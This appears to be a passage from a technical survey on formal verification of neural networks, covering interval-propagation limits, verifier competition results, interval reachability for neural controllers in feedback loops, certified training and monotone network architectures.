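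Mirman and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has this problem, whatever its architecture. Their theorem states that if two inputs give the same output, some box strictly between them has an interval output that contains the shared value. A network that is negative at −2 and 2 and positive at 0 must cross zero on both sides of 0. The network is positive everywhere between the nearest crossings on either side of 0. But its output is zero at both crossings, so by the theorem some box strictly between them has an interval output that contains zero. Interval propagation therefore cannot prove that the network is positive on that box, even though it is.

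The small network shows why. Its two neurons output (0, 1) at x = −1 and (1, 0) at x = 1, and f is zero both times. The midpoint of these outputs, (0.5, 0.5), also gives zero, although no input produces it. Over the input box from −0.5 to 0.5, each neuron ranges from 0 to 0.5, so the interval enclosure includes the midpoint. In the general proof, the enclosure likewise includes the midpoint wherever the network adds numbers, and an induction over the network's operations carries the midpoint back to a smaller box of inputs.

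Networks with one hidden layer have a stronger limitation. Mirman and colleagues consider points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, labelled alternately −1 and +1. They show that for 2/α + 5 points or more, with 2/α rounded up, no such network can output the label at each point and also be proved by intervals to keep the right sign within a distance α of it. For α = 0.1, this rules out 25 points, even though the regions to be proved are only 0.2 wide and have gaps of 1.8 between them. The network's output has to rise and fall repeatedly to follow the labels, and a ReLU neuron that bends the function once stays active from there on. The neurons' rising and falling slopes cancel in the function itself, but interval propagation adds up their sizes. With enough points, even a narrow interval gets an output range that includes zero.

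### Why the approximation theorem still holds

An earlier theorem seems to contradict this. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that for any continuous function on a box and any tolerance, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on every smaller box are within that tolerance of the function's true minimum and maximum. Zi Wang and colleagues later showed that two hidden layers are enough.

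A second hidden layer can make a large difference. The function ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) can also be written as

1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x + 1))

and in this form x appears only once. For x between 0 and 1, the inner neuron ranges from 1 to 2, the outer one is always zero, and intervals give exactly 1.

The three-point example can be rebuilt in a similar way, by stacking thin slices:

f(x) = −2 + 0.1 · Σ ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − 10(x + a)) − ReLU(1 − 10(a − x)))

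The sum has thirty slices, one for each a = 0.1, 0.2, …, 3. Each slice is 1 when x is well inside the interval from −a to a, falls to 0 over the last 0.1 before either end, and is 0 outside. Between −3 and 3, the total is again exactly 1 − |x|. On a box from −r to r, the interval bounds are exactly 1 for every slice with a at least r + 0.1, because both of its inner neurons are zero throughout the box. Only the slice with the nearest edge outside the box can have an error, which lowers the bound on the total by at most 0.05. The interval bounds are now enough to prove that f is positive on the box for every r below 0.95, compared with 0.5 for the two-neuron version of the same function. Slices half as thick would raise the limit to 0.975.

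The two theorems do not conflict, because no number of slices reaches 1. The impossibility theorem relies on boxes that come arbitrarily close to the points where the network changes sign, while the approximation theorem allows a small tolerance there. The result on one hidden layer doesn't conflict with the approximation theorem either, because the approximating networks have more than one hidden layer.

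Mirman and colleagues suggest that their results explain why networks that intervals can verify are less accurate than ordinary ones. The approximation theorem weakens that explanation for deeper networks. If the classes are further apart than the distances to be verified, there is a network that intervals can verify at those distances. That network may be enormous, and Mirman and colleagues point out that converting an arbitrary network into such a form is NP-hard. A later section discusses whether training can find one.

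The three-point limit is specific to intervals. On a box from −r to r, the chords for the two neurons in 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) add up to exactly r, so linear bounds give the true minimum, 1 − r, and prove every statement that intervals could not. Tighter methods also have limits. In 2019, Hadi Salman and colleagues found that even the best bounds from enclosing each neuron in a separate convex shape were often far from the exact answer, and they called this limit a "convex relaxation barrier". In 2024, Baader and colleagues showed that the more precise of the common relaxations can exactly bound networks for a larger class of functions of one variable. But for some functions of several variables, including convex ones that never decrease, no ReLU network gets exact bounds from any relaxation that treats neurons one at a time. Verifiers get past this barrier by splitting the problem into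 cases or by adding constraints that involve several neurons together.

### What verifiers can prove in 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition runs verifiers on the same problems, with hardware of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a group of related problems generally has a total limit of six hours. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

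In the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94 per cent. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and refuted it in 1,182. Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

Many of the properties require that an image classifier's answer stay the same when every pixel changes by a small amount. Others concern collision warnings for aircraft, limits on power flows in an electrical grid, and whether an estimate of an engine part's remaining life moves in the right direction when a sensor reading changes. For the aircraft networks, which have 300 neurons and five inputs, the original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 of these problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

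A network's size is a poor guide to how hard its problems are. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for the largest network, an image classifier called VGG-16 with 138 million parameters, though some of these problems involved changing only one pixel. It solved only 62.5 per cent of those for two small vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the designers of the transformer benchmark had removed problems that a basic version of CROWN could already prove and those with easily found counterexamples. The share solved therefore depends heavily on the choice of problems. On two classifiers for the CIFAR-100 image set, with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the share solved rose from 64.5 per cent in 2025 to 80 per cent in 2026.

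One new benchmark in 2026 was chosen to be difficult. Its networks had been trained to be verifiable, but α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 properties undecided after running for up to 1,000 seconds on each. The benchmark uses 60 of the 60,000 properties, including 18 of the undecided ones. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 63 per cent of the 60, more than any other verifier.

The competition also shows how much branching contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples and then applies CROWN with optimised slopes, but never splits a problem. It proved 54 properties on the aircraft networks, while α,β-CROWN, which does split problems, proved 139.

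A sound algorithm can still give wrong answers if its program has a bug. The α,β-CROWN team designed a benchmark containing networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. In 2025, all 50 of its properties were false, yet one verifier reported proofs for 12 and another for 18. Rounding is a further problem because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues warn that a counterexample very close to the boundary can be valid on one machine and invalid on another. They name machine-checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

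Most of the properties concern a small neighbourhood of one input, whereas a bracket may need bounds over a large part of the state space. The closest match is the cersyve benchmark, which tests whether a learned safety certificate for a control system holds at every state in a bounded region. Several verifiers solved all 12 of its problems in 2026, but the networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs.

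## How well can a neural network be bracketed while it controls a system?

Bounding the closed loop takes more than bounding the network's outputs. The outputs change the state, which then feeds back into the network, so any looseness in the bounds at one moment widens the box containing the possible states at the next. How quickly the box widens depends largely on how we combine the network's bounds with the system's dynamics.

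### The network as an adversary

The simplest way is to bound the network's outputs over the whole current box and let the action be anything in that range. Suppose the heated room is between 14 and 16 degrees, where its network heats at between 1.5 and 3.5 degrees per hour. At 16 degrees the room loses 3 degrees per hour. Under this method the heater could be adding 3.5 there, so the upper corner of the box rises at 0.5 degrees per hour. By the same reasoning, the lower corner falls at 0.5. The network actually adds only 1.5 at 16 degrees, so the room cools.

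The box therefore grows like e^(0.5t), although the difference between any two real runs shrinks like e^(−1.5t). The method assumes that the network could give the most harmful output in its range anywhere in the box, even if it gives that output only at the opposite end. Stronger error correction makes real runs converge faster, but it also widens the range of outputs, so the method allows for more harm.

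### Bounding the network face by face

A run can leave a box only through one of its faces, so we only need to know what the network does on each face. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) puts the network's bounds into the embedding system. Jafarpour and colleagues call this the *interconnection* method in their longer follow-up paper. For the room, the upper face is the single temperature of 16 degrees, where the network heats at exactly 1.5, so the upper corner falls at the correct rate of 1.5 degrees per hour.

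With more than one variable, a face still contains a range of states. Jafarpour and colleagues use this example:

x₁' = −2x₁ + x₂

x₂' = x₁ − 2x₂ + u, with u = −3x₁ − 3x₂

The goal is to find boxes around zero, from −p to p in x₁ and from −q to q in x₂, that no run can leave. If the action can take any value in its whole range, no such box exists. At (0, q), on the box's upper edge, the action could be 3q, which the controller actually gives at (0, −q). Then x₂ would rise at a rate of −2q + 3q = q, and the run would leave the box.

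The interconnection method does better. On the face x₂ = q, the action is at most 3p − 3q, and the direct effect of x₁ is at most p, so

x₂' ≤ p − 2q + 3p − 3q = 4p − 5q

This is zero or negative if p is at most 1.25q. The faces in the x₁ direction require p to be at least 0.5q, so the method certifies every box with p between 0.5q and 1.25q.

It still misses some safe boxes, because the bound of 4p − 5q uses x₁ = p for the direct effect and x₁ = −p for the effect through the controller, and x₁ cannot have both values at once. The combined coefficient of x₁ in x₂' is 1 − 3 = −2, so x₂' ≤ 2p − 5q, and every box with p up to 2.5q is safe.

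### Adding before splitting

The *interaction* method, which Jafarpour and colleagues introduced in the longer paper, adds up the two effects before looking at their signs. Take linear dynamics x' = Ax + Bu, and suppose linear bound propagation encloses the network between two parallel functions over the current box, Cx + d_low and Cx + d_high. Then

x' = (A + BC)x + Be

where e is somewhere between d_low and d_high. The embedding system needs to know which effects raise a variable and which lower it. The interaction method splits A + BC into these two parts, while the interconnection method splits A and BC separately and adds the results. For the influence of variable j on the width of the box in direction i, this gives

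- interaction: |A_ij + (BC)_ij|
- interconnection: |A_ij| + |(BC)_ij|

The interaction term is never larger than the other term. The two are equal when the controller and the dynamics push the same way, so the improvement comes entirely from places where the controller opposes the dynamics, as stabilising controllers do. For the same reason, the box for the two heated rooms was wider when we counted the wall and the heater separately. The gap between d_low and d_high acts as a disturbance under both methods.

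Jafarpour and colleagues prove that, for linear dynamics, the interaction box always lies inside the interconnection box. The corners of the interaction box never move outward faster than those of the interconnection box, so the comparison theorem applies as before.

The diagonal entries, A_ii + (BC)_ii, are the same under both methods in continuous time, so a system with one variable cannot tell the methods apart. In discrete time it can. Consider

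x⁺ = 1.5x + u, with u = −x

Without the controller, this system is unstable, because the difference between two runs grows by half at every step. The controller stabilizes it, so the difference halves at every step instead. The interaction method correctly computes this factor as 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, while splitting first gives 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. After ten steps, a box of width 1 has shrunk to about 0.001 under the interaction method, but has grown to more than 9,500 under splitting first. Bounding the network on the box's faces does not help, because a discrete step can jump over a face.

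Agents that act at intervals have the same problem even in a continuous world. If the room's network reads the thermometer once an hour, a room now at its upper bound may have been anywhere in the box when the network last set the heater. For a room that starts between 14 and 16 degrees, holding the heater's whole range of outputs for an hour gives bounds of 13.61 and 16.39 degrees. The exact bounds are 14.82 and 15.18.

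### Nonlinear dynamics

If the dynamics are nonlinear, A and B change from state to state. The interaction method then writes the dynamics as their value at one corner of the box plus a slope times the distance from that corner, so it needs bounds on the slopes over the whole box. These bounds take time to compute and get looser as the box grows. The proof that the interaction box is tighter no longer applies when the dynamics are nonlinear.

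In a small test by Jafarpour and colleagues, with x₁ and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1, which method gave the tighter bounds depended on the function. For (x₁ + x₂)², plain interval arithmetic gave the exact range, 0 to 0.04, while their best method based on slopes at a corner gave −0.08 to 0.08. For x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, the corner method gave the exact range, −0.18 to 0.22, while interval arithmetic gave −0.22 to 0.22. The corner method took over a hundred times as long, but still only 0.2 milliseconds.

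Jafarpour and colleagues found a similar pattern in a closed loop, using a vehicle model with four state variables and a network with two layers of 100 neurons. The network had learned to imitate a controller that drives to a target around an obstacle. Using the whole output range was fastest but gave the loosest bounds. The interconnection method gave tighter bounds and was only slightly slower. The interaction method took considerably longer. Its bounds were the tightest at first, but they lost accuracy over longer horizons as the bounds on the slopes worsened. A variant that changes one variable at a time, and so bounds most slopes over smaller boxes, was much more accurate with almost the same amount of computation. They also ran both methods together and kept the tighter bounds, so the result is never looser than that of either method alone.

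### The ReachMM experiments

Jafarpour and colleagues implemented these methods in a Python program called ReachMM. At every time step, it bounds the network once and advances the embedding system once. Using CROWN to bound a network with k layers of M neurons takes on the order of k²M³ operations, so doubling the width of the layers multiplies the number of operations by about eight.

For linear dynamics, they tested the interaction method on a *double integrator*, a standard model in which the controller sets the acceleration of an object and the state is its position and velocity. The network had two hidden layers, of ten and five neurons, and the run lasted five steps. They ran each program with a fast and a slow setting and measured the area of the final enclosure:

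- ReachMM took 0.10 seconds for an area of 0.062, or 1.76 seconds for 0.0099.
- ReachLP, splitting the starting box into equal parts, took 0.21 seconds for 0.15, or 3.15 seconds for 0.010.
- ReachLP, choosing its splits with the help of simulations, took 0.91 seconds for 0.53, or 2.16 seconds for 0.088.
- ReachLipBnB, which uses Lipschitz constants and branch and bound, took 0.96 seconds for 0.54, or 3.68 seconds for 0.012.

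ReachMM performs better at both settings, though at the slow one it mainly saves time. The interaction method explains only part of this advantage. Jafarpour and colleagues note that for linear dynamics it is equivalent to a bound that ReachLP already used, so the advantage over ReachLP must come from the adaptive splitting and the implementation.

The next tests came from ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for programs that verify closed loops. The competing programs were POLAR and JuliaReach, which describe the state at each moment as a polynomial in the starting state plus a small error. Polynomials can represent how variables depend on one another, which a box cannot do.

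In the cruise control task, the car ahead brakes, and the verification program must show that the following car keeps a safe distance for five seconds. The system has six state variables and is controlled by a network with five layers of 20 neurons, which updates its action every 0.1 seconds. ReachMM took 0.40 seconds, POLAR took 1.39 and JuliaReach took 0.26. In the docking task, the program must show that, for 40 seconds, a spacecraft flies more slowly the closer it gets to another one. The network controlling it has two main layers of 256 neurons each. ReachMM proved this for four starting sets in 0.24 seconds, while POLAR took 43.7 seconds.

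In the third task, TORA, the controller steadies a cart on a spring by swinging a weight. The cart must reach a target region within five seconds. ReachMM needed nearly all the available techniques: both methods at once, slopes taken from four corners, and the sum and difference of two variables as redundant variables. Its computation took 5.59 seconds, compared with 0.14 for POLAR and 0.69 for JuliaReach.

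ReachMM could not verify any of the other benchmarks in that year's competition. Jafarpour and colleagues attribute this to long horizons and accumulating error. Even the best possible embedding system can have an error proportional to the size of the starting box, so a perfect bound on the network would not have removed the problem.

Boxes did much better as the number of variables grew. In the last experiment, a line of vehicles moves in a plane, each with two position and two velocity variables. A network with two layers of 100 neurons steers the leader, and each of the other vehicles uses a simple formula to follow the one in front. The table gives the time in seconds to bound 1.5 seconds of motion.

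| Vehicles | States | Interconnection | Interaction | POLAR | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 9.35 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.40 | 1.37 | 14.2 | 12.6 |
| 9 | 36 | 0.57 | 3.14 | 43.4 | 59.9 |
| 20 | 80 | 1.00 | 9.74 | 316 | failed |
| 50 | 200 | 2.42 | 46.4 | 4,256 | – |

With 200 states, the interconnection method was about 1,760 times as fast as POLAR, and the interaction method was about 90 times as fast. The competing methods were also tested on an easier version of the problem, which left out the disturbances and the limit on acceleration.

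The experiment is less demanding than its 200 states suggest. It has only one network, with four inputs, however long the line is. Each position is uncertain by 0.05 at the start, and the velocities are known exactly. Jafarpour and colleagues find their interaction method tighter than their other method, but they do not compare the tightness of either method with that of POLAR.

ReachMM's computed bounds are also less rigorous than JuliaReach's. The theorems assume exact solutions of the embedding system, but the experiments use Euler's method, which approximates the solution with a straight line over each short time step. JuliaReach includes the integration error in its bounds, and ReachMM may be faster partly because it doesn't.

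### Safety filters, learned dynamics and invariant sets

The longer paper appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* in 2024, and others have since applied the approach to different kinds of loop. One of these contains a *safety filter*, which changes the actions of an ordinary controller as little as possible to keep the state in a safe set. The filter solves an optimisation problem at every moment, which makes the loop slow to simulate. A filter can also trap the system. In one example, the controller alone brings every run to the origin, but with the filter some runs stop permanently at the edge of an obstacle.

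Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese (2025), in *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers*, trained a network to imitate the filter and bracketed the loop that contains the network. They then widened the box to cover the difference between network and filter. If their actions never differ by more than M, the distance r between the two runs satisfies

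r' ≤ c·r + ℓM

where ℓ measures how strongly actions affect the state and c is the rate at which the loop drives nearby runs apart. The comparison lemma turns this into a bound on r. If c is constant and negative, r never exceeds ℓM/|c|. If c is positive, the bound grows exponentially.

The tests covered two systems, each with two state variables, over ten seconds. For the system with the trap, the network had four layers of 400 neurons, and bounding the runs from 12 starting boxes took about 2.15 seconds in total. The bounds were tight enough to show which starting boxes lead to the origin and which lead to the trap. The other system had two safety constraints and a network with three layers of 500 neurons, and bounding the runs from nine starting boxes took about 2.7 seconds.

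The weak point is the value of M, which Ajeyemi and colleagues set to 0.19 and 0.26, the largest errors they report from training on grids of more than 90,000 points. The network might differ more from the filter between grid points, so the guarantee for the filter holds only if those figures also cover the differences there. The bracket around the network's own loop does not depend on them.

A network can also supply the dynamics themselves, as in a *neural ordinary differential equation*, x' = N(x), where the network N gives the rate of change. Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2026), in *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE*, built embedding systems for such models. Since the paths of a differential equation cannot cross, they could also work from the boundary of the starting set rather than all of it. On two examples, a spiral and a system that settles at a fixed point, their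 boxes were faster to compute but looser than the more elaborate shapes that two established programs, CORA and NNV 2.0, use. They recommend the method for high-dimensional and real-time use, but two examples are weak evidence for that.

Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, consider a known model with a network added to correct its errors. They look for the states from which *some* choice of actions keeps the system within its limits forever. Suppose

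x⁺ = 2x + u + n(x)

where the action u is between −1 and 1 and the network's correction n is between −0.1 and 0.1. From x = 0.9, the action −1 leads to at most 1.8 − 1 + 0.1 = 0.9. Every state between −0.9 and 0.9 therefore has an action that keeps it in that range, whatever the correction is. Above 0.9, a correction of 0.1 would push the state further out however the controller responded.

With more variables, the difficulty is that there are infinitely many actions to try. Ye and colleagues divide the candidate set into a grid of boxes. For each box, they compute bounds on the next state that are linear in the action. These bounds enclose the possible next states, and the edges of the enclosure move as the action varies. Whether the enclosure fits inside the candidate set can change only when an edge crosses a grid line. These crossings divide the space of actions into finitely many regions,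 and one test per region is enough. The algorithm splits the boxes that fail, discards those that still fail at the finest resolution, and repeats until nothing changes. Ye and colleagues prove that it always finishes and that any set it returns has the required property. If the set is empty, the resolution may just have been too coarse.

### What programs can verify in 2026

The latest round of the competition gives the best picture of the present limits. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four programs on 12 benchmarks. Immrax, by Harapanahalli and Coogan, includes the interconnection method and the newer method, which uses shapes whose faces turn with the system. CORA and JuliaReach use more flexible shapes than boxes, and CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's linear bounds with polynomials. The table shows how many seconds each program took to prove some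 of the properties. A dash means no reported result.

| Task | States | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| TORA, tanh network | 4 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 8.0 | 10.5 | – | 7.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust network | 4 | not proved | 67 | – | 825 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | – | not proved |
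| Spacecraft docking | 4 | not proved | – | – | not proved |
| Navigation, ordinary network | 4 | 412 | 135 | – | not proved |
| Navigation, robust network | 4 | 2.3 | 22 | 33 | 7.6 |

ReachMM took 5.59 seconds on the TORA task and immrax takes 0.04, but the hardware and the control loop are both different. In the competition's loops, the network reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its action in between, while immrax models the network as reacting continuously. This difference can change whether a property holds. The other three programs proved that a single pendulum enters its target range by half a second and stays there. With continuous feedback from the same network, the pendulum misses that deadline, and immrax found a run that shows this. For a task about controlling the orientation of a satellite-like body, the competition report marks immrax's result as a violation in its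 table but describes the property as verified in its text.

The proofs for the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark have a different gap. The property should hold for every acceleration the pilot may choose, but the programs fixed the pilot's strategy in advance, always taking either the middle option or the one that brings the aircraft closest, so the proofs cover only those two strategies.

All the networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, according to Sasaki and colleagues. No system has more than 12 state variables. The longest tasks that any program proved for the full starting set last 50 control steps. CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, lasts 500 steps, and CORA could prove it only after cutting every side of the starting box to 40 per cent of its length, which leaves less than 3 per cent of the volume.

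The size of the starting set matters just as much for the quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors. JuliaReach could prove the property only when each side of the starting box was a hundred times shorter. CROWN-Reach covered the full set by cutting it into 1,024 parts, which took almost an hour. CORA covered it in 33 seconds without splitting it, so a better choice of shape helped far more here than splitting.

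Docking is still unsolved for the competition's starting set, although its dynamics are linear. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear speed limit. CORA's results suggest another cause, since its computed reachable set grew enormously over the 40 seconds while the simulated spacecraft appeared stable. JuliaReach could prove the property after the range of starting velocities was halved.

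The set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025. JuliaReach became much faster, cutting its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14, but it did not prove anything new. The largest differences in running time on a single task come from the network. The two navigation networks each have two hidden layers of 64 neurons and steer the same robot past the same obstacle. CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting for the network trained in the ordinary way, on single points, but only 2.3 seconds for the one trained on whole sets of states.

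## Can networks be trained or built to be easy to bracket?

Training can make a network much easier to bracket, as it did for the navigation network that CORA verified in 2.3 seconds instead of 412. It might also make the network worse at its job, though in principle it doesn't have to. We can rewrite the heated room's network as

u = 5 − max(0, 5 − max(0, 17.5 − x))

which gives the same heating as before at every temperature. Between 10 and 20 degrees, interval propagation put the original network's output between −2.5 and 7.5. For the rewritten network it gives exactly 0 to 5, because x now appears only once. The policy has not changed at all, only the weights that compute it.

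### Putting the bounds into the loss

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures its errors. For an image classifier, let m_i be the margin by which the score of the correct class exceeds the score of class i. A standard loss, with the sum running over the wrong classes, is

L = log(1 + Σ e^(−m_i))

*Certified training* replaces each margin with a lower bound M_i that holds for every permitted change to the image:

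L_ver = log(1 + Σ e^(−M_i))

Since L falls when any margin rises, L_ver is at least as large as the loss on the worst permitted image. The bounds usually come from interval propagation, and training can follow their gradients as it does those of the outputs. Training then favours weights that give narrow intervals and disfavours large outputs that cancel each other, like those in the room's original network.

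Sven Gowal and colleagues introduced this method in 2018, with the loss κ·L + (1 − κ)·L_ver. During training, they lowered κ from 1 to 0 and enlarged the permitted changes. A newer method, MTL-IBP, mixes L_ver with the loss on the worst image a search can find. Another, SABR, propagates only a small box around such an image. SABR's bounds are not sound, but they don't need to be, because a verifier checks the finished network.

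*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compared these methods after tuning each with the same automated search. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network's answer stays correct under every permitted change. The table gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy, both in per cent. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1.

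| Images | Largest change per pixel | Gowal's method | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.3 | 98.5 / 94.0 | 98.7 / 93.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (photos, 10 classes) | 2/255 | 69.2 / 56.0 | 79.9 / 64.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 54.2 / 35.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet (photos, 200 classes) | 1/255 | 32.1 / 21.6 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

The loss of accuracy is small for digits and large for photographs. Mirman and colleagues note that the best ordinary classifiers exceed 95 per cent on CIFAR-10, though those classifiers use different networks. The table also somewhat overstates the methods' performance, because Kaulen and colleagues tuned them on the test images to match earlier work. When they tuned on separate images instead, the results were almost always worse.

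Some of the loss of accuracy that earlier papers reported came from poor tuning. On Tiny ImageNet, SABR's original paper reported 28.9 per cent ordinary accuracy and 20.5 per cent certified accuracy. With better settings, the same method reached 40.6 per cent ordinary and 28.9 per cent certified accuracy.

Tuning helped much less for the larger changes on CIFAR-10, where certified accuracy has stayed near 35 per cent since the first method. Loose bounds explain little of this. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained a published MTL-IBP network for changes of 8/255, its ordinary accuracy was 54.3 per cent. Under attack, it classified only 38.1 per cent of the test images correctly, and no verifier can certify more than that. CROWN certified 32.3 per cent without any branching, so a perfect verifier could add at most six points. On the remaining images, the network makes real errors, with or without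 an attack. Networks trained only to resist attacks also lose accuracy, so we can't tell from these numbers how much of this network's loss came from making it resist changes and how much from making that resistance provable with intervals.

### Networks that are monotone by construction

If a network's output never decreases when an input rises, running it at the lower and upper corners of a box gives the minimal inclusion function. The simplest way to build such a network is to forbid negative weights. *Learning Monotone Dynamics by Neural Networks* (2020) does this for networks that predict a system's next state, resetting negative weights after each training update. The learned model is then a monotone system, so the runs from the lower and upper corners of a box of starting states bracket every run that starts inside it.

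But with ReLUs, this rule also excludes many monotone functions. The ReLU is *convex*, meaning that its graph never rises above a chord, and nonnegative weights preserve convexity from layer to layer. Mikulincer and Reichman (2022), in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, give the example of √x between 0 and 1, which every such network approximates with an error of at least 1/8 somewhere in that range. Suppose the error is never more than c. The network's output is then at most c at x = 0 and at most 1 + c at x = 1, so by convexity it is at most 1/4 + c at x = 1/4. But √(1/4) is 1/2, so the output there must be at least 1/2 − c. Both can hold only if c is at least 1/8.

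The room's policy isn't convex either, because it levels off at both ends. Nonnegative weights can't produce it, even if we feed the network −x to make the heating fall with temperature. The rewritten formula at the start of this section does produce it, with a single weight of −1 in each layer. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) explain why negative weights work in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*. Two sign changes cancel, but they make the ReLU between them bend downward, since −max(0, −z) = min(0, z). A network that alternates between upward and downward bends can approximate any monotone function, and four layers with no positive weights are enough.

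Sartor and colleagues then removed the sign constraint altogether. Each of their layers computes

W⁺·σ(x) + W⁻·σ(−x) + b

where σ is the ReLU, W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. As x rises, σ(−x) falls, and the negative weight turns this fall into a rise. On five data sets, the design matched or beat eight other monotone methods. One of these was the deep lattice network, which stores values at the corners of a grid, interpolates between them, and stays monotone because the stored values never fall along the chosen inputs. On heart disease data, the lattice network was 86 per cent accurate and the new design 94 per cent. But every method in the comparison was monotone, so the results don't show what an unrestricted network would have achieved. The constraint was also light in places. In the data set with the most inputs, it applied to only 8 of 280.

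Another construction leaves the signs of the weights free. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, start with a network g whose slope in every input lies between −λ and λ, and add λ times the sum of the inputs that should have a rising effect:

f(x) = g(x) + λ·Σ x_i

The slopes of f in those inputs then lie between 0 and 2λ. To limit the slopes of g, Nolte and colleagues limit the size of the weights in each layer. Under such limits a ReLU network can't represent |x|, because a ReLU flattens part of its input and the next layers cannot amplify the rest to compensate. They therefore use an activation that sorts its inputs, which doesn't reduce the slope. With λ large enough, the design can approximate any monotone function that has a finite Lipschitz constant, and the designer knows a bound on that constant in advance.

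Nolte and colleagues built it for LHCb, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Protons collide there 40 million times a second, and software must decide immediately which collisions to record. Heavy particles typically travel a measurable distance before they decay, and their decay products have high momentum perpendicular to the beam. The physicists want the score to rise with both quantities, even for unusual collisions missing from the simulated training data. According to *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (2023), these networks have replaced the decision trees that selected heavy-particle decays in earlier runs. *Development of the Topological Trigger for LHCb Run 3* (2023) adds that limiting the Lipschitz constant caps the effect of small changes in the detector.

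A monotone network cannot learn a task whose correct answer both rises and falls as an input increases. Suppose a car has to pass an obstacle on the nearer side. The car should steer left if it is just to the left of the obstacle and right if it is just to the right, but near either edge of the road it should steer back towards the middle. No monotone function of the car's position can produce this steering.

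Requiring every neuron to be monotone can make a network much larger, even when the target function is monotone. Mikulincer and Reichman construct a monotone function of d inputs that an unrestricted network of threshold neurons, which output only 0 or 1, can approximate with a number of neurons polynomial in d. If all weights must be nonnegative, which makes every neuron monotone, the number grows exponentially with a power of d. Better training can't avoid this growth. The theorem doesn't cover the network of Nolte and colleagues, which is monotone only as a whole, so it remains open whether that network would also have to be so large.

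### A monotone policy in a loop that is not monotone

The LHCb network scores collisions and does not influence the next one. An agent's actions do come back to it, and then a monotone policy doesn't guarantee a monotone closed loop. Suppose a boiler heats a radiator, which heats a room. Let x₁ and x₂ be the temperatures of the room and the radiator, measured from their resting values in suitable units:

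x₁' = −x₁ + x₂

x₂' = −x₂ + u, with u = −4x₁

The policy is monotone, since the heating always falls as the room gets warmer. The building is a monotone system too, because more heat never makes the room or the radiator cooler. If one run starts at rest and a second starts with the room a degree warmer, the boiler turns down in the second run, so its radiator immediately becomes cooler than in the first. The difference between the two room temperatures follows e^(−t)·cos 2t, so the room that started warmer becomes the cooler one after about 0.79 units of time.

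*Oscillations in I/O monotone systems under negative feedback* treats this as the general pattern: monotone parts joined by negative feedback form a non-monotone whole. *A Remark on Monotone I/O Systems* restores monotonicity by using two copies of the system, as an embedding system does. Here the widths of the embedding system's box obey

w₁' = −w₁ + w₂, w₂' = −w₂ + 4w₁

These are the equations of the same building with the policy u = +4x₁, which heats more as the room gets warmer. That loop is monotone, and its temperatures grow like e^t. The box that bounds the temperatures under the sensible controller grows at the same rate, although the true temperatures settle like e^(−t).

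Under the policy u = −k·x₁, the temperatures settle for every positive k, but the box shrinks only if k is below 1, so a designer who insists on a shrinking box must accept a weak controller. If sunlight warms the room at a constant rate s, the temperature settles s/(1 + k) too high, which is s/5 when k = 4 but more than s/2 when k is below 1.

This trade-off holds for boxes in these coordinates, but not for every shape. Along every run of the loop with k = 4, the quantity 4x₁² + x₂² shrinks like e^(−2t), so an ellipse easily brackets the strong controller.

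### Training a controller to stay inside a set

If the shape matters this much, it makes sense to choose the shape first and train the controller to respect it. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, begin with a case in which a box is hopeless, the double integrator, with position x₁ and velocity x₂:

x₁' = x₂, x₂' = u

No controller can keep this object in a box around zero. At the corner where position and velocity are both highest, the velocity is positive, so the position rises past its limit whatever input u the controller chooses.

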